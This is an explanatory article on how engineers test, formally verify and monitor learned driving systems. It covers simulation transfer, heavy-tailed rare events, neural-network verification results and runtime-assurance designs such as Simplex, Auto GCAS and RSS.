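The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 failures, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 underlying causes. They wrote patches for four of the causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects. This is a much better way to find and repair faults than waiting for crashes. But the search was designed to find failures, so its 2.5 per cent failure rate doesn't tell us how often Apollo fails in real situations. Repairing a fault in a tested scenario also doesn't show that the fault is rare in general.

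The tests reached 63 per cent of the possible outcomes of the yes-or-no decisions in the planner's code. From that figure, engineers can at least see how much the tests missed. A neural network has far fewer such decisions written into its code, so running every line would show very little about how the network behaves.

### Does a simulated result carry over to the road?

A simulated crash is fairly easy to check, because engineers can recreate the scene on a track and see if the car fails there too. Simulated passes are harder to check. If engineers repeat 50 of them on a track and the car passes every time, the rule of three implies that up to 6 per cent of the simulator's passes could still be wrong. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong would take about 3,000 track tests without a failure, so simulation reduces the need for real driving but doesn't remove it.

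Engineers can't judge a simulator by eye, because images that look right can still produce the wrong behaviour. Ghalan and colleagues tried to reproduce the fog in the CARLA simulator with a standard equation for how fog dims and whitens a scene. The equation matched CARLA's images well, accounting for about 85 per cent of the variation in the road area, but a steering network reacted far more strongly to the equation's fog than to CARLA's. Both fogs were artificial, so the result doesn't show which is closer to real fog.

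The same researchers found that testing only the most severe version of a condition can miss the worst case. They calculated how far low sun would bias the steering of a network trained only in clear conditions. On a simulated city road, the bias was 37 per cent of the safe limit at full strength but 187 per cent at an intermediate strength. The team made the intermediate images by blending a clear picture with a low-sun one, and hasn't yet driven the simulated car in those conditions. The calculation was also unreliable at full strength, where it put the bias within the safe limit but the car left its lane on every lap.

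A network can even give the right output in a simulator for the wrong reason. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, paired real street photographs with computer-generated copies. They estimated which parts of each image a network relies on by looking for the smallest change that would noticeably shift its output. If a steering network uses the lane markings in the photograph but the sky in the generated copy, it may steer correctly in both and still fail when the sky changes.

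One study compared ten image generators on three perception networks. Similarity between a generated image and the photograph, or between a network's outputs for the two, was at best a weak guide to whether the network relied on the same parts of the scene in both. The method for finding those parts is noisy, and the study used only one set of street scenes, so the result casts doubt on common ways of checking simulators but doesn't measure how often simulated tests are wrong. Earlier work cited in the study found limited transfer from virtual to physical tests, and disagreement between tests on recorded data and closed-loop tests.

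Simulated results probably carry over to real roads best when they test planning and the positions of other vehicles are known, as when another car cuts in. They are less reliable when the outcome depends on how fog or glare looks to a camera. Waymo's reconstruction of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, is closer to a test of planning. The simulated Waymo car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. It can't reveal the kinds of crash that only an automated car would have, because the reconstruction includes only crashes that people had.

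### Heavy-tailed surprises

Ghalan and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Koopman and Michael Wagner that road testing of whole vehicles can't by itself provide the confidence needed for deployment. Koopman has also argued that finding and fixing surprises one by one may never make a car safe enough, because the surprises may have a heavy tail. In a heavy tail, a large share of the total risk comes from a huge number of situations that are each extremely rare.

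Two hypothetical fleets show why the number of kinds of dangerous surprise matters. Each fleet meets a surprise once every million miles. The first faces only 10 kinds, each occurring once every 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, engineers have seen each kind about ten times and can fix them all. The second faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 10 billion miles. After the same distance, engineers have also seen about 100 surprises, but almost all are of different kinds. Fixing every one leaves about 99 per cent of the danger.

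Waymo replies that its cars have the experience of hundreds of human driving lifetimes, counting both road miles and simulation. It argues that their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers if they couldn't handle many of the difficult situations that people face. This is a strong answer to the claim that rare situations already make the cars more dangerous than people, because the crash statistics include injuries from such situations, however many kinds there are. People also sometimes crash in situations they have never seen before.

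The reply is weaker as a prediction, because it doesn't show that the crash rate will keep falling as engineers fix the problems they find, or that it will stay low on new roads. A surprise that could kill many people at once might also be too rare to have occurred yet. But Koopman's argument is strongest if each fix solves only one problem, and a network that learns to recognise one oddly marked closure may also handle many others.

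Developers could test which picture is more accurate by recording how often each kind of surprise recurs. The share of surprises whose kind has been seen only once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. That share would be close to zero in the first invented fleet and about 99 per cent in the second, even though both have the same crash record.

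## Can behaviour be proved safe without driving every case?

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that the outputs of some small networks stay within safe limits, without testing every input. A program calculates bounds on the output that hold for every input in a described set, even if the set is infinite. The method works well for collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, and researchers have recently tried it on small steering networks. It can't yet prove that a car will drive safely, mainly because nobody can describe all the scenes the car might meet.

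### Bound propagation and splitting

Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and the output

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose a system's input x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the system is safe as long as its output y stays below 1.6. An engineer could try a thousand values of x and see only safe outputs, but infinitely many values would remain untested.

Bound propagation pushes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output also lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.6.

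The limit is loose because it adds the largest output of each unit, although the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0. Splitting the range at 0.5 rules out that combination:

| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

Every x falls in one of the two halves, so y lies between 0 and 1.5, which proves that y stays below 1.6. Splitting the range of x into 16 equal pieces instead gives bounds of about 0.44 and 1.06, close to the true range of 0.5 to 1.

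The calculated range always includes the whole true range but may be wider, so a verifier that works correctly never proves a false claim, though it may miss some true ones. If the calculated range is too wide, the verifier can split the problem again or look for a counterexample, an input that breaks the rule.

Better verifiers track formulas as well as ranges. In this example, the first unit's output is never more than x, and the second's is exactly 1 − x. Adding them gives y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1 without any splitting.

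Splitting the inputs works only if there are few of them. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving each of the 3,072 numbers in a tiny colour image gives more than 10⁹²⁰. For images, verifiers usually split on the network's ReLU units instead, with one case in which a unit passes on its sum and another in which it outputs zero. Once the case for every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula whose limits are easy to calculate. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups.

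### The ACAS Xu proofs

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to an early prototype of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Earlier specialised tools had handled only about 20 units. The new program delayed splitting each unit as long as possible, and often had to split only about a tenth of the units before the rest were settled.

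The team checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Required output | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "no action" stays on the good side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Never "no action" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 8 hours |
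| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "No action" or "weak left" | Counterexample in the one network checked | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed that the network differed from the original table, as simulations had also shown. The team planned to correct this by retraining the network. They would then have to repeat any proof for it, because certified robustness can vary widely between training runs.

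A verifier can also expose a badly chosen requirement. One property required that "no action" never be the worst-scored option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed in 35 of the 36 networks for which the verifier reached an answer. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Each of these proofs covers a single forward pass, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the closed loop by working backwards from collisions. They divided positions, speeds and headings into a grid. They started with every state in which the aircraft were dangerously close and found the states from which the networks' advice would lead there one second later. They repeated this step until either no earlier states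 remained, which would prove the system safe, or they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 11 miles apart, which would mean an ordinary encounter could end in a collision.

They found such collisions, even though they had assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice instantly and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove that a version of the system that rounded its inputs to the grid was safe. The method only has to run the network, so it works for a network of any size, but the grid becomes unmanageable when there are more than a few inputs.

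### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The table shows how many properties the most successful reliable tool either proved or refuted with a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled |
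|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label if the camera moves 0.01 mm or turns very slightly | 99 of 100 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its full range | 123 of 200 |
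| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after limited changes to every pixel | 36 of 45 |

Some of the original checks on ACAS Xu took days or never finished, but three tools later settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. For traffic signs, all 36 settled cases were counterexamples, so no tool proved that any sign would keep its label.

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The tools had more trouble with the transformers, a type of network that most vision-language models use, than with VGG16, which is about 2,000 times larger. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the transformer test left out the easy cases. Some of the VGG16 properties also allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units almost unaffected.

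The properties are also much narrower than they may sound. A car at 40 mph travels 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second. If each proof covered a movement of 0.01 millimetres either way, an engineer would need 50,000 proofs to cover one metre of travel through one fixed scene.

Developers can train a network to make its behaviour easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, a task on which ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent accuracy. One network trained to resist changes of 2/255 in each pixel value classified 84 per cent of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66 per cent that such changes would not alter the correct answer. For changes of 8/255, those figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

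Verifiers can also have bugs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers in other tests. The transformer test contains few known counterexamples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, received one penalty. The second-placed tool received none, although Anthropic's Claude Code wrote it in two months under the direction of two researchers. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

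Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in the product. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that limits proved for exact arithmetic need not hold on real hardware, where rounding and the order of addition affect the output.

The competition also covers only single forward passes. Sasaki and colleagues report on a companion competition for closed-loop systems, in which four tools took part in 2026.

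### Steering through fog, darkness and low sun

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues published one of the first attempts to apply these methods to end-to-end driving. They used two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway loop and a city arterial with tighter bends. The networks received images from one front camera and controlled only the steering, five times a second, while the car held 20 mph.

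Each road had two networks, one trained only in clear conditions and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. Both learned from a larger network, which had learned from a conventional path-following program. Learning from the larger network kept them small enough to verify, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

The researchers first worked out how much steering error the car could tolerate. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car had

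(3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet,

to spare on each side. Now suppose the steering is wrong by a small constant angle e, in radians. A car with speed v and distance L between its axles turns away from its path at v × e / L radians per second. After t seconds it points v × e × t / L away from the lane's direction, so it drifts sideways at v² × e × t / L. Adding up the drift over T seconds gives

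sideways distance = v² × T² × e / (2L).

The car's speed was 8.94 metres per second and L was 3.005 metres. The researchers set T, the time for which an error persists, to 1.85 seconds. Setting the sideways distance to 0.668 metres then gives

e = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees.

The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 40 mph, with the same T, it would be only about 0.2 degrees.

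Next, the researchers needed a set of images. At each of many positions along the road, they had the simulator produce one clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined every blend of the two:

image = clear image + s × (changed image − clear image),

where s runs from 0 to 1. A single number s therefore describes the whole set, although thousands of pixel values change with it. The verifier split the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. With only four pieces, one of the limits came out 7 per cent above the tolerance, which shows how much splitting matters.

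The researchers averaged these steering changes over the route, because an error that soon reverses hardly affects the car's path. They counted a network as proved if the average stayed within the tolerance for every possible choice of s, even if s differed from one position to the next. The arterial had 133 positions, so trying even ten values of s at each would require 10¹³³ combinations. Their calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving the route once in the simulator.

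They also drove each network for three laps in each condition:

| Network | ReLU units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear training | 5,152 | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed training | 15,456 | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear training | 50,944 | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
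| Arterial, mixed training | 101,888 | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

All four networks also stayed in their lanes in clear conditions. Verification adds nothing there, because it measures only the change from the clear image.

The calculation matched the driving in 10 of the 12 cases, and the car never left its lane in a case that the verifier had proved. This is encouraging, but the highway results are weaker evidence than they appear because the researchers chose T from the highway laps, although the highway verdicts stay the same over a 1.7-fold range of T. The researchers reused that value on the arterial, where four of the six verdicts matched.

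In the two mismatches, fog and night, the network drove safely but the verifier could not prove it. No single strength of fog or darkness pushed the steering beyond the tolerance. The steering exceeded it, by about 20 per cent, only when the strength could vary from position to position in the most harmful way, which never happened in the simulator. A network can therefore fail verification because the set of conditions is too wide and includes some it will never meet.

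The arterial network's proof for low sun has the opposite problem. It covers only the extra steering error due to low sun, and this network already strayed by up to 1.30 feet in clear conditions. The car drifted as far as 2.19 feet, which used up the entire margin. So even a valid proof of this kind doesn't establish that the car will stay in its lane.

### How a worst case can lie between two tests

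The small network at the start of this section shows how a system can pass tests at both ends of a range and fail in the middle. Its output y is 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, but 0.5 at x = 0.5. If y had to stay above 0.6, the network would pass both end tests and fail for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. The output dips because one unit's contribution shrinks before the other's begins to grow.

A steering network has thousands of such units, which switch on and off at different strengths of fog, so the steering error can grow as the fog thickens and then shrink again. For the arterial network trained in clear conditions, the average error was 69 per cent of the tolerance in full fog but 101 per cent at a strength of 0.41. With low sun, the worst error also came at an intermediate strength. On the highway, however, the worst single strength was always full strength, so a test at full strength would have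 found it.

These intermediate results justify more testing but don't prove a fault on the road. A blend of a day image and a night image shows headlights at half brightness under a half-dark sky, which may not resemble dusk. Problems at intermediate strengths also can't explain why the arterial network left its lane in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. Errors in different bends may have cancelled out in the average, or once the car drifted, its camera may have recorded views outside the described set.

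### Describing road scenes in pixels

A proof covers only the set of inputs someone has described. For ACAS Xu, that set is easy to write down because each input is a physical quantity, such as a distance or a speed. "The intruder is directly ahead and approaching" can be written as a range for each of the five inputs.

No such description exists for "a lane that a road crew has closed". Even the smallest steering network received 7,056 numbers per image, and those numbers can vary enormously from one image of a closed lane to another. To write one, an engineer would need a rule that separates every image of a closed lane from every image of an open one. With that rule, the engineer could detect closed lanes without a network.

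Most verification research avoids this problem by starting with a real image and allowing small changes to every pixel. This is easy to describe but corresponds poorly to driving. Ghalan and colleagues point out that allowing changes large enough to turn a day image into a night one also allows images that no camera could produce. A network could fail on those images and still be safe on the road.

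Their blends are more realistic, but they need two images taken from exactly the same position. A simulator can supply these, but real photographs in good and bad weather usually come from separate drives, with different traffic and slightly different viewpoints. The team also had to leave out rain, because CARLA draws it partly at random and two images can't represent the randomness.

Another approach is to build a three-dimensional computer model of the scene and calculate the images from it. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) does this for a continuous range of camera positions and calculates limits on the value of every pixel the camera could record. This could eventually cover a car's movement past a row of cones much better than individual images do. But someone still has to model the cones, and the method can't cover toolboxes and tape that nobody thought to include. The limits also become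 loose when the calculation can't determine which object is in front of another.

The newest driving models can also be far larger than the networks that researchers have verified. With 3 billion parameters, Poutine is about 22 times as large as VGG16 and about 40,000 times as large as the small vision transformers that were so hard for the 2026 tools to verify. Faster verifiers would help with larger models, but the description of the road would still be missing.

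Engineers can avoid part of the problem by assuming that the vision network is accurate to within a certain error, then proving that the rest of the system is safe. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls such assumptions "perception contracts". If a network locates the edge of a lane to within 20 centimetres, for instance, engineers may be able to prove that the steering controller keeps the car in the lane. They would still have to test how often the network is that accurate, or check its accuracy during operation.

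This division would help with some of Waymo's failures more than others. Engineers could in principle prove that a planner never enters a lane marked as closed unless a person is in danger. That would stop a car from prioritising other freeway hazards over a closure, as some may have done in May 2026, but it wouldn't help if the vision network had marked the closed lane as open.

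## Can a monitor and a simpler fallback contain the failures?

A simple backup can contain a learned component's failures if it detects the danger in time and still has a safe action to take. Fighter aircraft carry such a system, which pulls them up before they hit the ground and has saved at least a dozen pilots. Containing failures is harder on roads, because many dangers are difficult for a simple program to recognise and stopping isn't always safe. Having the car ask a person for help has limits too, as Waymo found when San Francisco lost power in December 2025.

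### The Simplex design

Engineers can use a learned controller they can't verify if they pair it with a simple one they can verify and add a switch that chooses between the two. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered this design under the name Simplex. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

The switch depends on the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. For a car, a state might be its speed and its distance from an obstacle. At every step, the learned controller proposes a command, and the switch calculates the state that would follow. If that state is recoverable, the system carries out the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over while the system is still in a recoverable state.

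In symbols, let R be the set of recoverable states, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows if the system carries out command u in state x. The switch permits u only if

f(x, u) is in R.

A system that starts in R therefore stays in R, because every permitted command and every command from the simple controller keeps it there. This is true whatever the learned controller does, so even one that proposed commands at random would not cause an accident.

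Take a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) towards a stationary obstacle, with a simple controller that only brakes. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The switch checks the car every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared. If the switch allows this, the car will cover 1.5 metres before the next check and reach 15.2 metres per second. The total distance it needs is

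1.5 + 15.2 × 0.3 + 15.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 22.6 metres.

The switch therefore permits the command only if the obstacle is more than 22.6 metres away. A command to hold a steady speed would require more than 22.1 metres.

The guarantee fails if its numbers are wrong. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it would need 35 metres to stop. A switch set for dry roads would act too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 22 mph. Engineers can assume the road is always wet, but then the switch will also interrupt the learned controller on dry days, when the controller may have been about to steer safely around the obstacle.

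A full switch to the fallback is also abrupt. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, describes an alternative: a filter that changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires. With the obstacle 22.3 metres away, such a filter would block acceleration but let the car hold its speed for one more step. The filter on the pendulum network worked similarly.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

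The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, protects fighter aircraft from their pilots' mistakes. NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it over nearly three decades, and the US Air Force began installing it in F-16s in 2013. Ground collisions account for about half of F-16 losses and three-quarters of pilot deaths, according to AFRL. They can happen when pilots lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too closely on a target.

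Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map to keep predicting where an automatic recovery would take the aircraft, rather than storing a list of recoverable states. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the aircraft is clear.

By a rough calculation, a jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 180 metres of height in a one-second roll and another 470 metres in the 5 G pull-up. The recovery therefore has to begin at least 650 metres (2,100 feet) above the ground. Starting much earlier would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose.

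AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. It can be hard to know whether a pilot would have recovered unaided, but there is little doubt in two cases reported by Popular Science. Both pilots had passed out and regained consciousness during the pull-up, which began at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other.

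The same design could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network, because the monitor checks only the aircraft's path. But Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor in a car, because the ground is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always safe. A car's monitor has to detect obstacles that aren't on any map, and its emergency braking can cause a crash.

### Synergistic Simplex

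Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply the Simplex design to obstacles that a car's learned system has missed. They build on an earlier version called Perception Simplex. In both, a conventional program groups laser points into objects, and a proof shows that it will detect any obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the laser scanner and the program.

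This condition limits how fast the car can safely travel. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, the program always detects a one-metre-high obstacle within 35 metres, but a half-metre-high one only within 10 metres. If braking starts 0.4 seconds after detection, with the same dry-road braking as before, the maximum safe speed is 44 mph among the taller obstacles and 21 mph among the shorter ones.

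Perception Simplex often stops the car unnecessarily, because the conventional program doesn't detect lanes and may brake for an obstacle in the next one. The new design lets the safety layer and the learned system exchange information. If the safety layer rejects a plan, it sends the obstacle's position to the learned system, which computes another plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car brakes. The safety layer also uses the learned system's estimate of the lanes. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest.

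Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer can use such an output and keep its original guarantee if the output is independent of the function that the layer protects. That condition would fail if both obstacle detectors used the same learned program to clean up the laser data, because a single fault in that program could make both miss an obstacle. Lane detection doesn't feed into obstacle detection, so the researchers consider its output safe to use.

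They tested the design in the CARLA simulator with an end-to-end driving model. To make the model miss an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present.

| Position of the missed obstacle | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | New design with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's lane | Hit it in 10 of 10 runs | Stopped in time in 10 of 10 | Stopped in time in 10 of 10 |
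| In an adjacent lane | Finished the route in 10 of 10 | Finished in 1 of 10 | Finished in 7 of 10 |

The new design took about 15 seconds to finish the second route, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. The end-to-end model couldn't accept obstacle positions from outside, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 runs. They haven't yet tested both links in one system.

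The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it assumes the sensors work. The design also needs correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues rightly argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, like one with faulty brakes, but lane detection may be most likely to fail in the same places as obstacle detection. In a work zone where old painted lines cross new ones, the safety layer could assign a barrier to the wrong lane and only release the accelerator, where Perception Simplex would have braked. The researchers acknowledge that if both kinds of detection fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex, though no riskier than having no safety layer.

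The safety layer also checks only whether an obstacle exists, so it wouldn't have helped with the police officer's signal in Waymo's 2026 recalls, and it probably wouldn't have recognised a flat sheet of floodwater as an obstacle.

### How a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs

A laser can detect a barrier without identifying it, but a simple program can't check for every danger. Engineers can also have a monitor estimate whether the input is unlike the training data, and trust the network's output less if it is.

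The simplest method is to reject any output for which the network's own confidence is below, say, 90 per cent. This detects many mistakes because networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images, but it misses the most dangerous ones, which the network makes with high confidence.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. If five of them estimate the distance to a cone as 40, 41, 41, 42 and 43 metres, their estimate is probably sound. If they estimate 18, 29, 33, 55 and 70 metres, the monitor should reject the estimate. The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake, as in the earlier example, where all five would have driven through the tape.

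A monitor can also measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually by using the network's intermediate results rather than raw pixels. If one of these values averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 19 is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean and should trigger an alarm. But the network learned its features from the same limited data. If none of them responds to a thin strip of tape, the monitor can't distinguish a lane closed with tape from an open one.

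Cross-checks between sensors don't depend on the training data in the same way. If the camera network classifies the road as clear but the laser detects something solid 30 metres ahead, one of them must be wrong, and the car can slow down without identifying which. This works best when the sensors fail for different reasons. Glare blinds a camera but not a laser, while heavy rain can impair both.

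### A monitored landing system

A monitor's thresholds are useful only if the network's confidence is calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. The estimates also need to be sharp, that is, confident when the evidence allows it. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

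In work supported by Airbus, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) combined calibrated uncertainty estimates with a separate check (*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*). Their network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image and estimates a standard deviation for each corner's coordinates. A conventional calculation then works out the aircraft's position from the corners.

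The team trained the system on 10,093 images and tested it on 1,261 others. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, and each version could process 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The confidence estimates were nearly calibrated but slightly overconfident. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

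They don't trust those estimates on unfamiliar images, so they adapted a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Four corners give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation take only six numbers, which leaves two to check against. The program finds the position that fits the corners best and calculates where they should appear from there. It then compares these points with the network's output. Each difference counts for more if the network was confident. If the errors behave as the network predicts, the squared differences add up to more than s with probability

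e^(−s/2).

A threshold of 13.8 would therefore reject 1 good image in 1,000.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers applied the same error to their other test images, and the check clearly separated the altered outputs from the normal ones. This is a good result for one kind of mistake, but the faults were artificial. The check is also weaker when the errors at the four corners are related. If the network moved every corner 20 pixels to the left, the result would almost exactly match the view from an aircraft pointing slightly further right, and the check would pass it.

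The method works because engineers know the runway's exact shape in advance. A road crew can arrange cones in any shape, so a car has much less to check against.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that looks for very rare events will raise mostly false alarms, even if it is accurate. Suppose 1 scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of familiar ones. In 10 million scenes, it would raise

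- 95 correct alarms, from 100 unfamiliar scenes
- about 100,000 false alarms, from nearly 10 million familiar ones.

Only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is correct. If the monitor assesses one scene a second, a car will have 36 false alarms an hour and meet one unfamiliar scene every 28 hours. A car that stopped at each alarm would be useless and probably dangerous. If it asked a person instead, a fleet of 3,000 cars would send 108,000 requests an hour.

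Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would add only five correct alarms. To make half the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. If errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the rate to 1 in a million and still detect 86 per cent of unfamiliar scenes. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two.

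How a car responds to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. It can slow down by 3 mph at every alarm without much disruption, and reserve stops and calls for help for cases where several monitors agree.

### Safety envelopes for cars

Engineers can also enforce fixed rules about distance and speed, whatever the learned planner proposes. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. One rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

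gap = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at up to c, and that the car behind accelerates at up to a during its response time t, then brakes at b or harder.

If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least

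10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

Other rules cover cutting in, giving way and driving where something blocks the view. If every road user followed all these rules, and the assumptions about braking and response held, no car would cause a collision. A short conventional program can check a proposed path against them, which makes RSS attractive as a monitor.

RSS assumes that the car has the correct position and speed of everything around it. If perception reports the car in front at 20 metres per second when it is doing 15, a gap of 40 metres passes the check, even though the safe gap is 51 metres. The rules also cover only other road users, so they wouldn't keep a car out of an empty lane closed by a row of cones.

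*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) addresses perception errors directly by reversing the perception contracts described earlier. A second learned model uses the network's output to estimate the range of true situations that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If the network reports a car 30 metres ahead in fog, and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 36 metres, the controller acts as if it were 22.

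The researchers tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had made the car unsafe. The correction made 33 of them safe and increased the average journey time in the corrected scenarios by only 2.8 per cent. They attribute the other 12 failures to the true situation falling outside the estimated range. A conservative rule can therefore compensate for perception errors of a known size, but engineers still have to estimate that size from data.

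### Unsafe stops and shared blind spots

A driverless car's last resort is usually to stop. Stopping is safe on a quiet street but not on a fast road, as the pile-up behind the stranded Waymo on US 101 showed. Pulling over is better, but the car needs working perception to find a safe place. An aircraft in flight cannot stop or pull over, so its fallback must keep it flying.

Waiting can also cause trouble. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, describes cars that ran out of battery power in a traffic jam. A car with a flat battery can't move aside even after the original problem has gone.

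The backup may also fail in the same situations as the system it protects. Suppose a learned component misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and a monitor misses 1 in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 in a million. But if, for example, they share a dirty camera, the monitor might miss half the obstacles that the component misses, and both would miss 1 in 20,000. The monitor would remove only half the danger, even though it would catch 99 per cent of obstacles in a test on ordinary ones.

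### Remote assistance

A driverless car that can't decide what to do can request help from a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. They answer specific questions, and the car can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, about one for every 43 cars.

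*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, surveyed seven US companies. All of them refused to say how often remote staff help their cars, so outsiders can't tell how close the staff are to their limit. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. The US has no federal standards for this work.

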